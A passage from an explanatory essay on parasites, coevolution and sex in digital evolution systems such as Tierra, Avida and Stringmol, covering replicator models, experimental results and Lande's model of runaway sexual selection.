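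Ray called these programs social and thought that selection favoured them because they were 24% shorter than the ancestor. They had shortened their patterns from four markers to three, which left eight possible patterns instead of sixteen. Catching one another's jumps helped them cope with having so few patterns. In the 1993 essay, Ray compared this cooperation with that of ants and bees, which help close relatives reproduce. The comparison is loose, because a neighbour gives up almost nothing when another program's processor passes through its last few instructions. 61acg needs similar code in the right place, which a population of close relatives provides.

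A program of only 27 instructions, 27aab, can also exploit social programs to reproduce. It sits in the gap between two of them and takes over the processor as it passes from one to the other. It loads its own address and length into the processor, then passes control to the social program below, skipping the step in which that program would have measured itself. The social program then copies 27aab instead of itself. Such programs, which Ray called cheaters, invaded long after the original parasites had died out.

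The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions, or roughly three and a half days on the laptop. The evidence for how each type works is good, because the system saved successful genotypes and Ray could read their code and run them in controlled combinations. But Ray did not report how many runs went through the full sequence, so we don't know how often it occurs or whether this order is typical. According to *Tierra's missing neutrality*, most programs in Tierra interact in pairs, and interactions among three or more are very rare. This kind of cheating involves three programs, so it may be much less common than simple parasitism.

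### Hosts and parasites together

Ray switched off mutation to study how the different types affected one another's numbers. When parasites were present, he also required programs to produce offspring identical to themselves, because parasites tend to mix up pieces of code and could keep evolution going without mutation.

The numbers of hosts and parasites then rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey. When parasites became common, fewer hosts remained, and many parasites were too far from a copy routine to use one. The reaper's rules helped to drive the cycles, because failed searches counted as errors, which moved the parasites up the reaper's queue and hastened their deaths. As the parasites declined, the hosts recovered.

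Some hosts could also coexist without parasites. In trials between two types, programs of 79 instructions coexisted in stable cycles with programs of 80 or 81. When the lengths differed more, population sizes varied less regularly, and a 93-instruction type died out after about 6 million executed instructions. An 89-instruction type that needed about 40% more steps than normal to reproduce lasted less than a million executed instructions.

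Ray then started a soup with 20 types of host, each of a different length. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he added one parasite, 45aaa, to the same starting mix, the parasite and 15 types of host remained after the same time. Ray suggested that the parasite acted as a keystone species, one whose presence keeps competitors from eliminating each other.

The difference is large, but Ray reported only one run with the parasite and one without. The soup holds only a few hundred programs, so chance can eliminate a rare type. Counting survivors at a fixed time also can't show whether the types would coexist lastingly or might just be dying out more slowly. And Ray had studied ecology in detail only in soups that favoured small programs, where 45aaa has its greatest advantage over its hosts.

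Evidence for cooperation between different types is weaker still. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* lists symbiosis and parasitism among the behaviours that Tierra's programs showed as they diversified. But Ray produced the clearest case of symbiosis by hand, splitting the ancestor's functions between a program of 46 instructions and one of 64. The two formed a stable partnership in which neither could reproduce alone. Ray didn't know whether such partnerships had ever evolved without help.

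### How much the rules contributed

Tierra had no rule for parasitism, and Ray wrote the ancestor as a debugging aid whose only function was to copy itself. Parasites, hyperparasites, social programs and cheaters therefore all arose without being designed. But they all depended on Tierra allowing programs to execute other programs' code.

Tierra's settings allowed programs to execute each other's code. Ray and Hart explain that the system can protect a program's memory against reading, writing or execution by other programs, but by default protects it only against writing. If Tierra had also blocked execution, 45aaa's call to its neighbour's copy routine would have failed. The hyperparasite could not have captured a parasite's processor either, since it does so only after the parasite has begun executing the hyperparasite's code. The closest thing to a control experiment is Avida, where programs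 have separate memories and parasites can infect hosts only through a mechanism that experimenters provide.

The pattern search was just as important. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that the programs unexpectedly used it to interact with each other.

Other details probably affected how soon parasites appeared more than whether they could appear. The ancestor's copy routine is in a separate section, whose label differs by one bit from the label that marks the end of the program. If the labels had differed by more bits, this route to 45aaa would have needed more mutations. But a program can lose access to its own copy routine in many other ways, and any mutation that both cuts off access and shortens the program could produce a competitive parasite.

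Two further groups of runs show that the result was repeatable. In *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems*, Adami used a slightly different instruction set and an ancestor of 82 instructions. The main experiment had 80 runs at eight mutation rates and gave extra processor time to programs that learned to add two numbers. Parasites evolved again, although time slices did not favour short programs and parasitism earned no reward. Adami reports that an invasion could eliminate up to 90% of the types in the soup. He used such invasions as the worst case when calculating how much mutation a population could survive.

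Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* analysed a run of 6 billion instructions in which processor time was proportional to program length. One type, also labelled 45aaa, appeared after about 2 million instructions. The label means only that it was the first 45-instruction genotype recorded in that run, but its length and timing suggest the same mutation. These later runs used Ray's system with the same kind of pattern search, so they support the conclusion that Tierra readily produces parasites. They can't show how often parasites would arise under very different rules.

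### Does evolution in Tierra level off?

Ray initially thought that exploitation might keep evolution going. Each new parasite or defence changes the conditions under which other programs live, so selection can favour new traits. On this view, increases in complexity and diversity could keep leading to further increases, even in a simple soup where memory and processor time never change.

Ray's own measurements already showed limits to evolution in Tierra. In runs that favoured short programs, genomes shrank quickly and then stopped shrinking, at 22 instructions in the best case and at 27 or 30 in others. The 22-instruction program made its first copy in 146 steps, compared with the ancestor's 839, so evolution had made copying 5.75 times as efficient. But the runs that stopped at 27 or 30 had become stuck at lengths that were clearly not the shortest possible.

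One much longer run produced a more complex improvement. After 15 billion instructions, Ray examined a program whose copying loop copied three instructions on each pass instead of one. Programmers call this technique loop unrolling. It saves time because the program checks whether it has finished, and jumps back to the start of the loop, less often. The loop took six steps to copy each instruction, while the ancestor's took ten. The program had also evolved to request twice as much memory as its 36-instruction genome needed. In that run, processor time was proportional to the memory a program occupied, so the empty space doubled the program's share of processor time.

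Standish tested for a general increase in complexity by estimating how much of a program's code affects its behaviour. If ω different programs of length ℓ behave the same way, each has a complexity of ℓ − log₃₂ ω instructions. For example, an 80-instruction program with 32^20 equivalents would have a complexity of 60. Standish treated programs as equivalent if they had the same effects in paired encounters with the other types in the run. There are too many possible programs to test every one, so Standish based the estimates on variants a few mutations away.

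Genomes grew to as many as 526 instructions during this run, but complexity did not increase. Standish sorted the programs into 26 types with distinct behaviour. The ancestor had the highest estimated complexity, about 70, while the nine types that first appeared after 2 billion instructions had estimated complexities between about 26 and 44. Much of the additional code evidently had little effect on how programs behaved towards each other. Standish concluded that Tierra and Avida produce a rich variety of programs at first but "ultimately peter out". Standish also noted that the run was not especially long and that complexity depends on how one defines behaviour.

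Ray later reached a similar view, writing in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long period of adaptation the original Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". The community as a whole might become more complex before then, but individual programs generally did not. The 15-billion-instruction program was one of a few exceptions. Ray's conclusion counts against the hope that an arms race would continue indefinitely, but it doesn't cast doubt on the parasites, which appeared early.

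Some critics thought this undermined the larger claim that Ray had created life. Ray had defined a living system as one that copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, meaning that it can keep producing new structures its designer did not plan. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* accepts that Tierra's programs copy themselves but argues that their evolution is not open-ended. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor finds that the theory behind Tierra and similar systems leaves out issues that matter for the evolution of novelty. Taylor argues that designers need to consider the environment and the interactions it allows, as well as the individual programs.

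Ray's next system, network Tierra, gave programs a more varied environment. It ran in the background on a network of computers and paused on any machine whose owner was using it, so the available processor time varied from machine to machine and hour to hour. Programs could collect information about other machines and move between them. Ray started the system with a program that had several threads of execution, which he compared to the cells of an animal. Two threads copied the genome, and eight collected and compared data about machines on the network. Ray wanted more specialised types of thread to evolve. In one lineage, the eight data-gathering threads divided their work between two groups that executed different code, so the program had three types of thread instead of two.

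## Why parasites persist and what they do to their hosts

In Tierra, hosts and parasites could coexist in lasting cycles, but in some other systems parasites destroy their hosts and then die out. The outcome depends largely on whether hosts copy themselves or each other, and two small models show why.

### Hosts that copy each other and hosts that copy themselves

In both models, x is the hosts' share of the population, y is the parasites' share, and f is the average copying rate. Subtracting f keeps the sum of the two shares at 1, much as the reaper keeps Tierra's soup from overfilling.

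In the mutual-copying model, a host can copy only other programs. The hosts' share x and the parasites' share y change according to dx/dt = x(ax − f) and dy/dt = y(bx − f), where a measures how readily hosts copy another host, b how readily they copy a parasite, and f is the total rate of copying. Both growth rates, ax and bx, depend on x because only hosts copy. Parasites therefore gain share whenever b exceeds a, even if they start out rare. But total copying falls as hosts become scarcer. If b is 1.78 times a, copying has dropped to 17% of its original rate by the time hosts make up a tenth of the population. Real programs also die, so copying eventually fails to keep up with deaths, and both hosts and parasites die out.

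Tierra is closer to the self-copying model, in which a host needs no other program but a parasite needs a host within reach. Here dx/dt = x(a − f) and dy/dt = y(bs − f), where a is the rate at which a host copies itself, b is the rate at which a parasite reproduces when it has a host, and s is the chance that it finds one. The two can coexist at steady numbers only if s = a/b. This balance tends to restore itself, because parasites find hosts less often when hosts become scarce and more often when hosts recover.

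If copying time is proportional to length, a 45-instruction parasite and an 80-instruction host reproduce equally fast when the parasite's chance of finding a host, s, is 45/80, or about 0.56. This can happen even when hosts are rare. If the programs lie in random order and a parasite can reach ten of them, it will find at least one host 56% of the time when hosts make up only about 8% of the population.

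This idealised model leaves out the fixed steps in reproduction, the reaper's treatment of errors, and the delays that turn a steady balance into the cycles Ray saw. It also assumes that all programs get equal turns on the processor. If turns were proportional to length, the parasite would have to find a host every time. Parasites nevertheless evolved in Adami's and Standish's runs, which did not favour short programs, so something outside the model must have helped them. Mutation may have done so, because it keeps turning hosts into new parasites.

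### Why defences tend not to last

In *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (2017), Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson argue that a population without parasites is evolutionarily unstable. They consider a replicator made up of instructions for making a copier and a tag by which the copier recognises what to copy. If an error deletes some of the instructions but leaves the tag intact, other replicators' copiers still recognise the shortened variant and finish copying it sooner, so it spreads as a parasite. Similarly, in the biologist Sol Spiegelman's test-tube experiments, viral RNA evolved into ever shorter molecules that could do little except attract a copying enzyme.

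A replicator could prevent this if its entire sequence served as the tag, since any deletion would make it unrecognisable. But checking a whole sequence takes more resources than checking a short tag, with no benefit while there are no parasites. Variants with shorter tags therefore take over, and parasites can arise again. Koonin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to every defence that uses resources. If such a defence eliminates parasites, selection begins to favour hosts that lack it.

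Their mathematical version adds deaths, limited resources and a defence of strength e to the mutual-copying model. The defence divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + e and the host's by 1 + αe, where α measures its cost. If hosts and parasites die at the same rate, the defence keeps out a rare parasite only if

(1 + e)/(1 + αe) > q,

where q is the parasite's copying rate divided by the host's when there is no defence. Take a parasite with q = 1.78. If α is 0.1, a defence that roughly halves the parasite's rate is enough, and it slows hosts by about 9%. If α is 0.5, the defence has to cut the parasite's rate to an eighth, and it slows hosts by 78%. Above an α of about 0.56, no defence of this kind is strong enough.

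Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018) found in *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* that, over the long run, hosts and parasites in this model can coexist only if the parasite's advantage exactly cancels the effect of the defence. Otherwise, either the parasite dies out or the whole population collapses. Berezovskaya and colleagues then changed one assumption, so that the parasite took everything it needed from its host and no longer competed for outside resources. Over a middle range of copying speeds, hosts and parasites could coexist in a steady balance or in lasting cycles, even though hosts still copied one another. A large enough disturbance could still destroy both.

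The argument for instability assumes that copying produces errors, that shorter sequences copy faster, and that the tag can be separated from at least some of the instructions. It also assumes that defences burden their hosts, and that hosts can lose them through small changes that leave the rest of the replicator working. Eric van Nimwegen, a biologist who reviewed the paper, pointed out that workable tags might be so isolated that mutation could rarely turn one into another. Koonin and colleagues replied that recognition signals are generally simple and easy to alter.

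Van Nimwegen accepted the evolutionary reasoning but rejected the paper's second argument, which derives the energy needed for defence from the minimum energy needed to erase information. He considered thermodynamics irrelevant because replicators use energy whenever they copy themselves. This dispute matters little for programs, since any check that takes processor time uses far more energy than the physical minimum. Van Nimwegen also suggested that perfectly defended hosts might persist alongside poorly defended ones on which parasites survive. That would be an exception to the claim that defences decay, but parasites would still persist.

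Software can be protected from parasites in a way that molecules cannot, because an operating system can stop programs from executing each other's code. No mutation in a program can remove that protection, and a program would gain nothing by being without it. A defence in the program's own genome, by contrast, uses some of the program's resources and can be lost by mutation. The argument therefore predicts parasites only where programs can use each other's copying code and have to evolve their own defences.

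### How space and compartments change the outcome

Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, studied Stringmol, a system in which programs copy each other, as in the mutual-copying model. A program binds to another program and copies it, but never copies itself directly. Each run began with identical hand-written copiers of 65 instructions, and parasites appeared almost immediately. These were short programs that the copiers copied but that could not copy anything in return.

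In earlier Stringmol experiments, any program could meet any other, and the populations soon went extinct. Hickinbotham and colleagues therefore placed the programs on a grid where they could interact only with their neighbours. Twelve of the 20 runs still went extinct, but eight lasted for the full two million time steps.

In the surviving run examined most closely, the copiers evolved a series of defences, one of which was to copy more slowly. Before copying its partner, a program overwrote its own code with the same code, which added a fixed delay. Suppose a copier has 40 instructions, a parasite has 20, and copying each instruction takes one step. Without the delay, copying the parasite takes 20 steps and copying another copier takes 40. With it, the times are 60 and 80 steps, so the parasite's advantage falls from a factor of 2 to 1.33. The rewriting also roughly doubled the mutation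 rate, since each pass could introduce errors.

Later copiers checked their partners. Partway through an interaction, execution moved to the partner's code and returned only if the partner contained the right instruction. A short parasite without that instruction got stuck and was not copied. New parasites soon got past this check, mostly because they arose from mutated copiers that already had the instruction. After further checks evolved, only 323 of 5,671 interactions were parasitic. Selection then favoured efficiency over defence, and by the end of the run parasites had returned and the population was shrinking. Koonin and colleagues predicted this decay of defences, though the detailed evidence comes from a single run.

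The grid helps because parasites kill off their hosts only locally. In Colizzi and Hogeweg's *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* (2016), simulated molecules form travelling waves. Hosts spread into empty space at the front, parasites multiply behind them, and both die out at the back, leaving space for other hosts. Thorough mixing breaks up these waves, and even hosts without parasites can then go extinct.

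Strong parasites also made the hosts better copiers. Each host in this model inherits a rate at which it binds to others to copy them. Without parasites, this rate fell almost to the minimum needed for survival, because a host that spends time copying others has less chance of leaving copies of itself. When parasites attracted copiers at least 1.7 times as strongly as hosts did, the rate rose to the highest value the model allowed. Colizzi and Hogeweg explain that strong parasites leave large empty areas behind them, and the hosts that copy fastest fill these areas first. Weaker parasites, which attracted copiers 1.1 to 1.4 times as strongly as hosts did, raised the rate only modestly.

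Parasites can also create opportunities for new kinds of host. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2008), in *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems*, simulated RNA-like sequences of 50 letters on a grid of 512 by 512 squares. A sequence could copy a neighbour if it folded into a particular shape and a loose end of the sequence paired with one of the neighbour's. The experimenters chose the shape, but they did not specify which sequences would be hosts or parasites. Each run began with identical copiers. When the error rate was 0.004 per letter, the population split into four types:

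- The C-catalyst copies other sequences and recognises them mainly by pairing its Cs with their Gs.
- The G-parasite, a descendant of the C-catalyst, has lost the copying shape but has long ends rich in G, which attract the C-catalyst.
- The A-catalyst recognises other sequences by pairing A with U, which allows it to escape the G-parasite.
- The U-parasite has ends rich in U and exploits the A-catalyst.

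The two catalysts need the same empty space, but the parasites allow them to coexist. The C-catalyst wins unless G-parasites are present, in which case the A-catalyst wins. As a result, waves of each catalyst, followed by its own parasite, keep invading the other's territory. In a run with a slightly higher error rate, the A-catalyst appeared only after the G-parasite was established. The populations quickly went extinct when Takeuchi and Hogeweg mixed them.

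The number of types rose as the error rate fell, from one at 0.015 errors per letter to two at 0.013, three at 0.008 and four at 0.004. Takeuchi and Hogeweg think that frequent errors do the most harm to new parasites, which are not yet good at exploiting hosts, and that without strong parasites the A-catalyst has no advantage. The same four types evolved from all five starting sequences they tried, although in one long run the G-parasite began to exploit the A-catalyst as well, and the U-parasite died out. Diversification could go no further once the types had used all four letters.

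Takeuchi and Hogeweg contrast this lasting diversity with Tierra, where relationships between different types tended to disappear as programs became more efficient at copying themselves. One possible reason, based on the self-copying model, is that a/b approaches 1 as hosts get shorter, so a parasite needs to find a host almost every time it searches. Eventually, a parasite saves too little copying to make up for its failed searches.

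Compartments can remove parasites altogether. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) describes a model of replicators inside primitive cells that divide their contents at random between two daughter cells. If the replicators copy themselves many times per cell division, parasites multiply rapidly, use up the cell's resources and disappear with it. But if copying happens once per division, some daughter cells receive no parasites, and their descendants take over. For example, if a cell contains two parasites and each is equally likely to enter either daughter, a given daughter has a one-in-four chance of receiving neither.

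This process can be fast. In the simulations in *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* (2020), parasites copied themselves 50% faster than useful genes and made up a quarter of all copies at the start, but they had almost vanished after about 16 generations. Parasites and useful genes did not coexist under any tested conditions. These results limit how far the 2017 argument applies, because selection between compartments can remove parasites even if the replicators have no defence of their own. Avida's separate memories are an extreme case of compartments.

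### The parasites that experimenters added to Avida

*Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity* (Zaman, Devangam and Ofria, 2011) describes how Avida's parasites work. A parasite copies its genome as a host does, then uses an "inject" instruction to send the offspring to a random place in the population. The offspring survives only if it lands in an uninfected host that performs at least one of the same tasks. It then runs there as a second thread, and the experimenter sets its share of the host's processor cycles. If it takes every cycle, the host cannot reproduce, and the two populations rise and fall like predators and prey. If it takes half, their numbers settle into a stable balance. In the main experiments, parasites took 80% of the cycles.

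Hosts can't escape parasites by giving up all tasks, because they need to perform at least one to get the resource they need to reproduce. The first hosts and parasites in these experiments can perform only NOT, which flips every bit of a number. To become resistant, a host therefore has to gain another task and lose NOT. A parasite can overcome this resistance by evolving the new task too. The experimenters blocked some other means of escape. For instance, they denied hosts the instructions for creating threads, because a host with many threads could have reduced the parasite's share.

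In the Avida experiments, researchers wrote the first parasite themselves and usually released several hundred copies a few thousand time units into the run. Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, state that Avida's free-living programs cannot evolve into parasites, or parasites into free-living programs. In Tierra, parasites arose from hosts by mutation. The Avida experiments therefore can't show how readily parasites arise, but they are much better than Tierra for measuring what parasites do, because researchers can run the same population with and without them.

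### Parasites and the evolution of complex tasks

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) made that comparison with 50 runs of each kind. Hosts could obtain the same resource by performing any of nine logical tasks, and harder tasks brought no extra reward. NAND was the only logic instruction, so the experimenters measured a task's complexity by the minimum number of NAND operations it needs. NOT needs one, while EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit, needs five. The shortest program that performs EQU has nearly 20 instructions that must work together.

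EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations that had parasites and in none of the 50 that didn't. Average complexity also rose much faster and further with parasites. It rose slightly without them, probably because the hosts began with one of the simplest possible tasks, so random change could hardly make them less complex. When the experimenters removed the parasites halfway through another set of runs, the hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites but more complex than those that never had any.

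In an earlier Avida experiment without parasites, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but only because the experimenters rewarded each simpler task. The parasites had a comparable effect without those rewards.

The need to escape parasites doesn't fully explain this. A parasite that performs a complex task gains no access to hosts that perform simpler ones, so hosts and parasites could have alternated forever between two easy tasks. The first new task to evolve was indeed easy, with an average complexity of only 1.10. Zaman and colleagues propose that the parasites retained a kind of memory. Individual parasites often performed four or five tasks, including ones that few hosts still used, while most hosts performed only one. A host that went back to an old task would therefore meet parasites that could already infect it, so the tasks that remained safe were increasingly the hard ones.

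Three further experiments tested this explanation. The first used one host and one parasite at a time instead of populations. In each of 50 rounds, the experimenters chose a host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then a parasite mutant that could infect that host. The hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. This fits the memory explanation, because parasites chosen only for infecting the current host are under little selection to keep the ability to infect earlier ones.

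In the second experiment, hosts evolved against a fixed mixture of parasites taken from the midpoint of an earlier run. In the third, the parasites changed exactly as they had in an earlier run, regardless of what the new hosts did. In both, hosts became more complex than those that evolved without parasites, but less complex than those that fully coevolved with them. Zaman and colleagues conclude that parasites must respond to their particular hosts to have the full effect. The second experiment is better evidence for this, because hosts drove the fixed parasites extinct in only three of 49 runs. In the third, 30 of the parasite populations died out, and their absence may explain some of the shortfall in complexity.

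Other runs started with hosts and parasites that could perform only EQU. Complexity fell at first as hosts escaped to easier tasks. With parasites, it then levelled off well above where it did without them, at about the same level as in the runs that began with NOT. So parasites seem to maintain complex tasks as well as help them evolve.

Hosts that had evolved with parasites could also switch tasks more easily. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host from each population and tested every possible single-instruction change. Mutations that replaced one task with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. When the researchers compared only hosts that performed identical tasks, these mutations tended to be less frequent, but the difference remained. They suggest that lineages able to switch tasks in one step survived more often, because a host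 that has to gain a new task before losing the old one can still be infected in the meantime.

This kind of evolvability makes it easier to escape parasites, but the experiment did not test whether the same hosts would adapt faster to other challenges. The increase in complexity also depended on Avida's rules, which made hosts vulnerable through the tasks they needed for food and offered only one other task as simple as NOT. In Standish's Tierra run, where programs only had to copy themselves, complexity did not increase. Parasites may therefore push hosts towards complex tasks only if the environment lets hosts live by doing such tasks instead.

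### Parasites and diversity

In their 2011 experiments, Zaman, Devangam and Ofria measured host diversity with the Shannon index, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the proportion of hosts that perform a particular combination of tasks. The index is higher when there are more types of host and when hosts are spread more evenly among them. In runs where the parasites survived, they raised the index by 1.78 on average, equivalent to about six times as many equally common types.

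Some of this diversity could have arisen because mutation kept supplying new types. To test this, the experimenters switched off mutation halfway through and let the populations settle. Hosts with parasites still had an index 1.15 higher than hosts without, equivalent to about three times as many types. Parasites therefore helped to keep existing types from displacing one another. This is stronger evidence than Ray's single pair of Tierra runs, because the experiment used dozens of independent populations and stopped mutation at a fixed point.

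The family trees from the 2014 experiments also suggest that parasites kept old lineages alive. In populations with parasites, the last common ancestor of all the surviving hosts typically lived 3% of the way through the run, compared with 70% in populations without them. Several old lineages survived side by side in the populations with parasites, whereas single lineages had repeatedly taken over the others.

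A wider range of resources can produce about as much diversity as parasites do. Acosta and Zaman (2022), in *Ecological Opportunity and Necessity*, varied both and found that hosts evolving with parasites performed much rarer and presumably more complex tasks, even where overall diversity was similar. But parasites often died out when there were many resources, in five of ten runs with ten resources and in seven of ten with twenty. In Avida, such losses are permanent because no host can give rise to a new parasite.

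Parasites that persist adapt to how likely their hosts are to die out. Strona and Lafferty (2016), in *Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile*, evolved 100 Avida communities, then removed the hosts one type at a time and counted how many types of parasite remained. Parasites lasted well when hosts disappeared in the order in which they tended to die out naturally. Specialised parasites had evolved mainly on hosts that were unlikely to die out, while the more vulnerable hosts had parasites that could also live on other hosts. Parasites died out sooner when hosts disappeared in random order, especially in communities that had evolved for longer under stable conditions. Strona and Lafferty kept only communities in which parasites had survived, so their results describe established parasites and provide little evidence about how often parasites become established.

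In the 2023 study, Strona and colleagues took parasites from earlier stages of Avida communities and released them into later stages of the same communities. They compared each community with an identical one that received no old parasites. Later hosts might have kept their resistance to these parasites, or lost it once the parasites were gone, as one would expect from the instability argument.

Most introductions had little effect. On average, an introduced parasite outlasted about a third of the resident parasites that were at least as numerous. Only 3.1% of introduced lineages survived for 50,000 time units or more, compared with 5.4% of resident lineages. Over the 2,500 time units after an introduction, the number of host types differed from the control by only 0.3% on average. But when an introduced lineage survived for at least 50,000 time units, the community had fewer host types than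 its control in 89.5% of cases, with an average loss of 4.1% and a maximum of 31.9%. About 1.1% of all introductions led to large changes in host diversity, including some gains of up to 12%. Strona and colleagues found these cases highly unpredictable.

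## Exchange of code, mate choice and sexual selection

Tierra's parasites used other programs' code and also moved pieces of it from one program to another. Ray called this "ad hoc sexuality" but had not worked out how it happened. He suspected that the parasites' searches did not distinguish the code of living programs from that of dead ones or half-finished copies. For example, if a program found the start marker in its own code and the end marker in a dead neighbour's, it would copy a stretch that included parts of both.

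Sexual selection depends on recombination. In Tierra, recombination was an irregular by-product of faulty copying, so researchers could not switch it on and off to test its effects. Avida later made that possible.

### Sex in Avida

*Digital Sex* (Misevic, 2006) added a second reproduction instruction to Avida. The ordinary instruction releases a program's copy straight into the population, while the new one holds the copy in a "birth chamber" until a second copy arrives. The system then picks two random points on the circular genomes, swaps the stretch between those points and releases both offspring.

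Releasing both offspring means these programs avoid the main disadvantage of sex in animals. If half of a population is male and males bear no young, an asexual population of the same size can grow twice as fast. Misevic left this disadvantage out, which makes it easier for sex to succeed.

The first experiment tested whether sex protects small populations from Muller's ratchet. In a small population, the programs with the fewest harmful mutations can die out by chance. An asexual population has almost no way to recover them, so harmful mutations accumulate. Recombination can rebuild a genome without these mutations from two genomes that carry different ones. Misevic ran 100 sexual and 100 asexual populations at each of 30 combinations of population size and mutation rate. Survival differed in 13 combinations, always in favor of the sexual populations. For example, when populations had room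 for 32 programs and offspring averaged ten mutations each, 70 sexual populations survived but only 18 asexual ones.

These numbers are less decisive than they look, because at each mutation rate all the sexual populations descended from one evolved program and all the asexual populations from another. The results may partly reflect which two programs Misevic picked. Among populations of four programs with 0.3 mutations per offspring, 41 sexual and 8 asexual populations survived, but 42% of single mutations were lethal to the asexual ancestor, compared with 24% for the sexual one. In somewhat larger populations, the surviving asexual programs were often fitter than the sexual ones.

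Sex had a clearer effect on how genomes were organised. Misevic compared 100 sexual and 100 asexual populations after more than 10,000 generations. Their ancestors differed only in how they divided. The instructions for each logical task lay closer together in sexual programs. Misevic's index of compactness is 0 if a task depends on two instructions on opposite sides of the genome, and approaches 1 if they are neighbours. The index averaged 0.82 in sexual populations and 0.70 in asexual ones. Different tasks also shared fewer instructions in sexual programs.

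A compact group of instructions is more likely to survive recombination intact. If the group spans a tenth of the genome, at least one of the two random cut points falls inside it in 19% of swaps (1 − 0.9²), compared with 75% if it spans half the genome. Sexual programs also tolerated mutations better, typically keeping about 28% of their fitness after a single random change, compared with 17% for asexual programs.

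The sexual populations also reached higher fitness, but this advantage disappeared when Misevic excluded the 35 sexual and 9 asexual populations whose genomes had at least doubled in length. The differences in organisation largely remained.

In another experiment, mutations could switch a program between sexual and asexual division, so sexual and asexual lineages competed directly. Avida's nine usual tasks always earned a reward. Of another 68 tasks, 25 sped up a program that performed them and 43 slowed it down. At regular intervals, one helpful task and one harmful task, chosen at random, swapped roles. Misevic tried six intervals and four combinations of reward and penalty, with 40 populations for each, half of which had previously evolved sexually and half asexually.

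Sexual reproduction did best when rewards were large and tasks often switched between helpful and harmful. In one treatment, a helpful task multiplied a program's energy by 32, a harmful one halved it, and a pair of tasks exchanged roles every one or two generations. More than 65% of those populations were mostly sexual at the end. When rewards were no larger than penalties, asexual programs prevailed however often the tasks switched. They also prevailed, even with the large rewards, when only 10 of the 68 tasks were helpful at a time. A population's previous way of reproducing mattered at first, but much less by the second half of the runs.

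In a Caltech article, Adami predicted that researchers would probably first observe selection for exchanging genetic material in digital organisms. Misevic's experiment comes close to this, but the programs did not have to evolve the exchange from scratch, because a single mutation could give them an instruction that already performed it. The programs also could not choose mates, because genomes were paired as they reached the birth chamber.

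### Fisher's runaway process

Once mates can be choosy, a preference can spread even if it brings no practical benefit. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained how in 1915 and 1930. In the usual version, males display and females choose:

- Some males have a conspicuous trait, and some females prefer it. As *Runaway Sexual Selection without Genetic Correlations* recounts, Fisher thought that the trait would at first also give males a small advantage in survival.
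- Females with the preference mate more often with males that have the trait, so their offspring tend to inherit genes for both. The two sets of genes become correlated even if they are on different chromosomes, as a teaching page from UC Santa Cruz points out.
- Males with the trait get more mates, so genes for the trait spread. Because of the correlation, genes for the preference spread with them.
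- More females now prefer the trait, which increases its advantage, and the cycle repeats.

A female's mating preference can spread even if choosy females have no more offspring than others, because the preference tends to occur in the same families as a trait that selection favours directly. Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012) describe this as indirect selection on the preference.

The biologists Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick turned the argument into mathematics in the early 1980s. In one of Lande's models, z is the average size of the male trait, y is the average size that females prefer, and θ is the size that is best for survival. Four more quantities matter:

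- ω² measures how far males can depart from θ before their survival suffers much. A large ω² means weak selection on survival.
- ν² measures how far a male can depart from a female's ideal before she becomes much less likely to accept him. A small ν² means choosy females.
- G is the genetic variance of the trait.
- B is the genetic covariance between trait and preference, which measures how strongly offspring inherit them together.

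If selection is weak, the net pull on the trait in each generation is approximately

β = (y − z)/ν² − (z − θ)/ω².

The first term is selection by female preference, and the second is the opposing selection for survival. Each generation, the trait changes by Gβ/2 and the preference by Bβ/2. The changes are halved because selection acts only on males, while offspring inherit from both parents.

The two pulls cancel when y = (1 + α)z − αθ, where α = ν²/ω². This equation describes a whole line of possible balances, one for every average preference. Let D be the amount by which the preference exceeds the value that would balance the current trait, so that D = y − (1 + α)z + αθ. The net pull β is then D/ν², and in one generation D changes by [B − (1 + α)G] × D/(2ν²). Any small imbalance therefore grows if

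B/G > 1 + α.

Runaway sexual selection requires the preference to respond so strongly to selection on the trait that the preference keeps moving ahead of the trait.

Suppose θ = 0, ν² = 20, ω² = 100 and G = 1. Then α is 0.2, and runaway requires B to exceed 1.2. If trait and preference both start at 0 and chance raises the average preference to 1, D is 1 and the net pull is 0.05, so the trait grows by 0.025 in the next generation. With B = 0.5, the preference grows by only 0.0125 and the imbalance shrinks by 1.75%. Trait and preference eventually settle at about 1.43 and 1.71, so males still have a larger trait than is best for survival. With B = 2, the preference grows by 0.05, twice as much as the trait. The imbalance increases by 2% per generation and doubles about every 35 generations.

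The condition implies that runaway is more likely when selection on survival is weak and females are choosy, since both make α smaller. *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations* reports the same result for a related model, and adds that high heritability of the trait and the preference also makes runaway more likely.

This condition is hard to meet. If H is the genetic variance of the preference and r is the genetic correlation between preference and trait, then B/G = r√(H/G). With a correlation of 0.3, runaway in the example above would require preferences to have more than 16 times as much genetic variance as the trait. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* checked Lande's condition in simulated populations where each female preferred a particular size of trait. No run met it from generation 100 to generation 10,000.

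Runaway selection happens readily in other models. In *Evolution of female multiple mating*, preferences and displays that did not reduce fitness consistently increased together until they reached a limit set by the simulation. *Runaway Sexual Selection without Genetic Correlations* describes a model in which social influences can start the process before any genetic correlation exists. So Fisher's argument is logically sound, but how often runaway selection should happen depends heavily on how mates choose.

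### Displays that indicate quality

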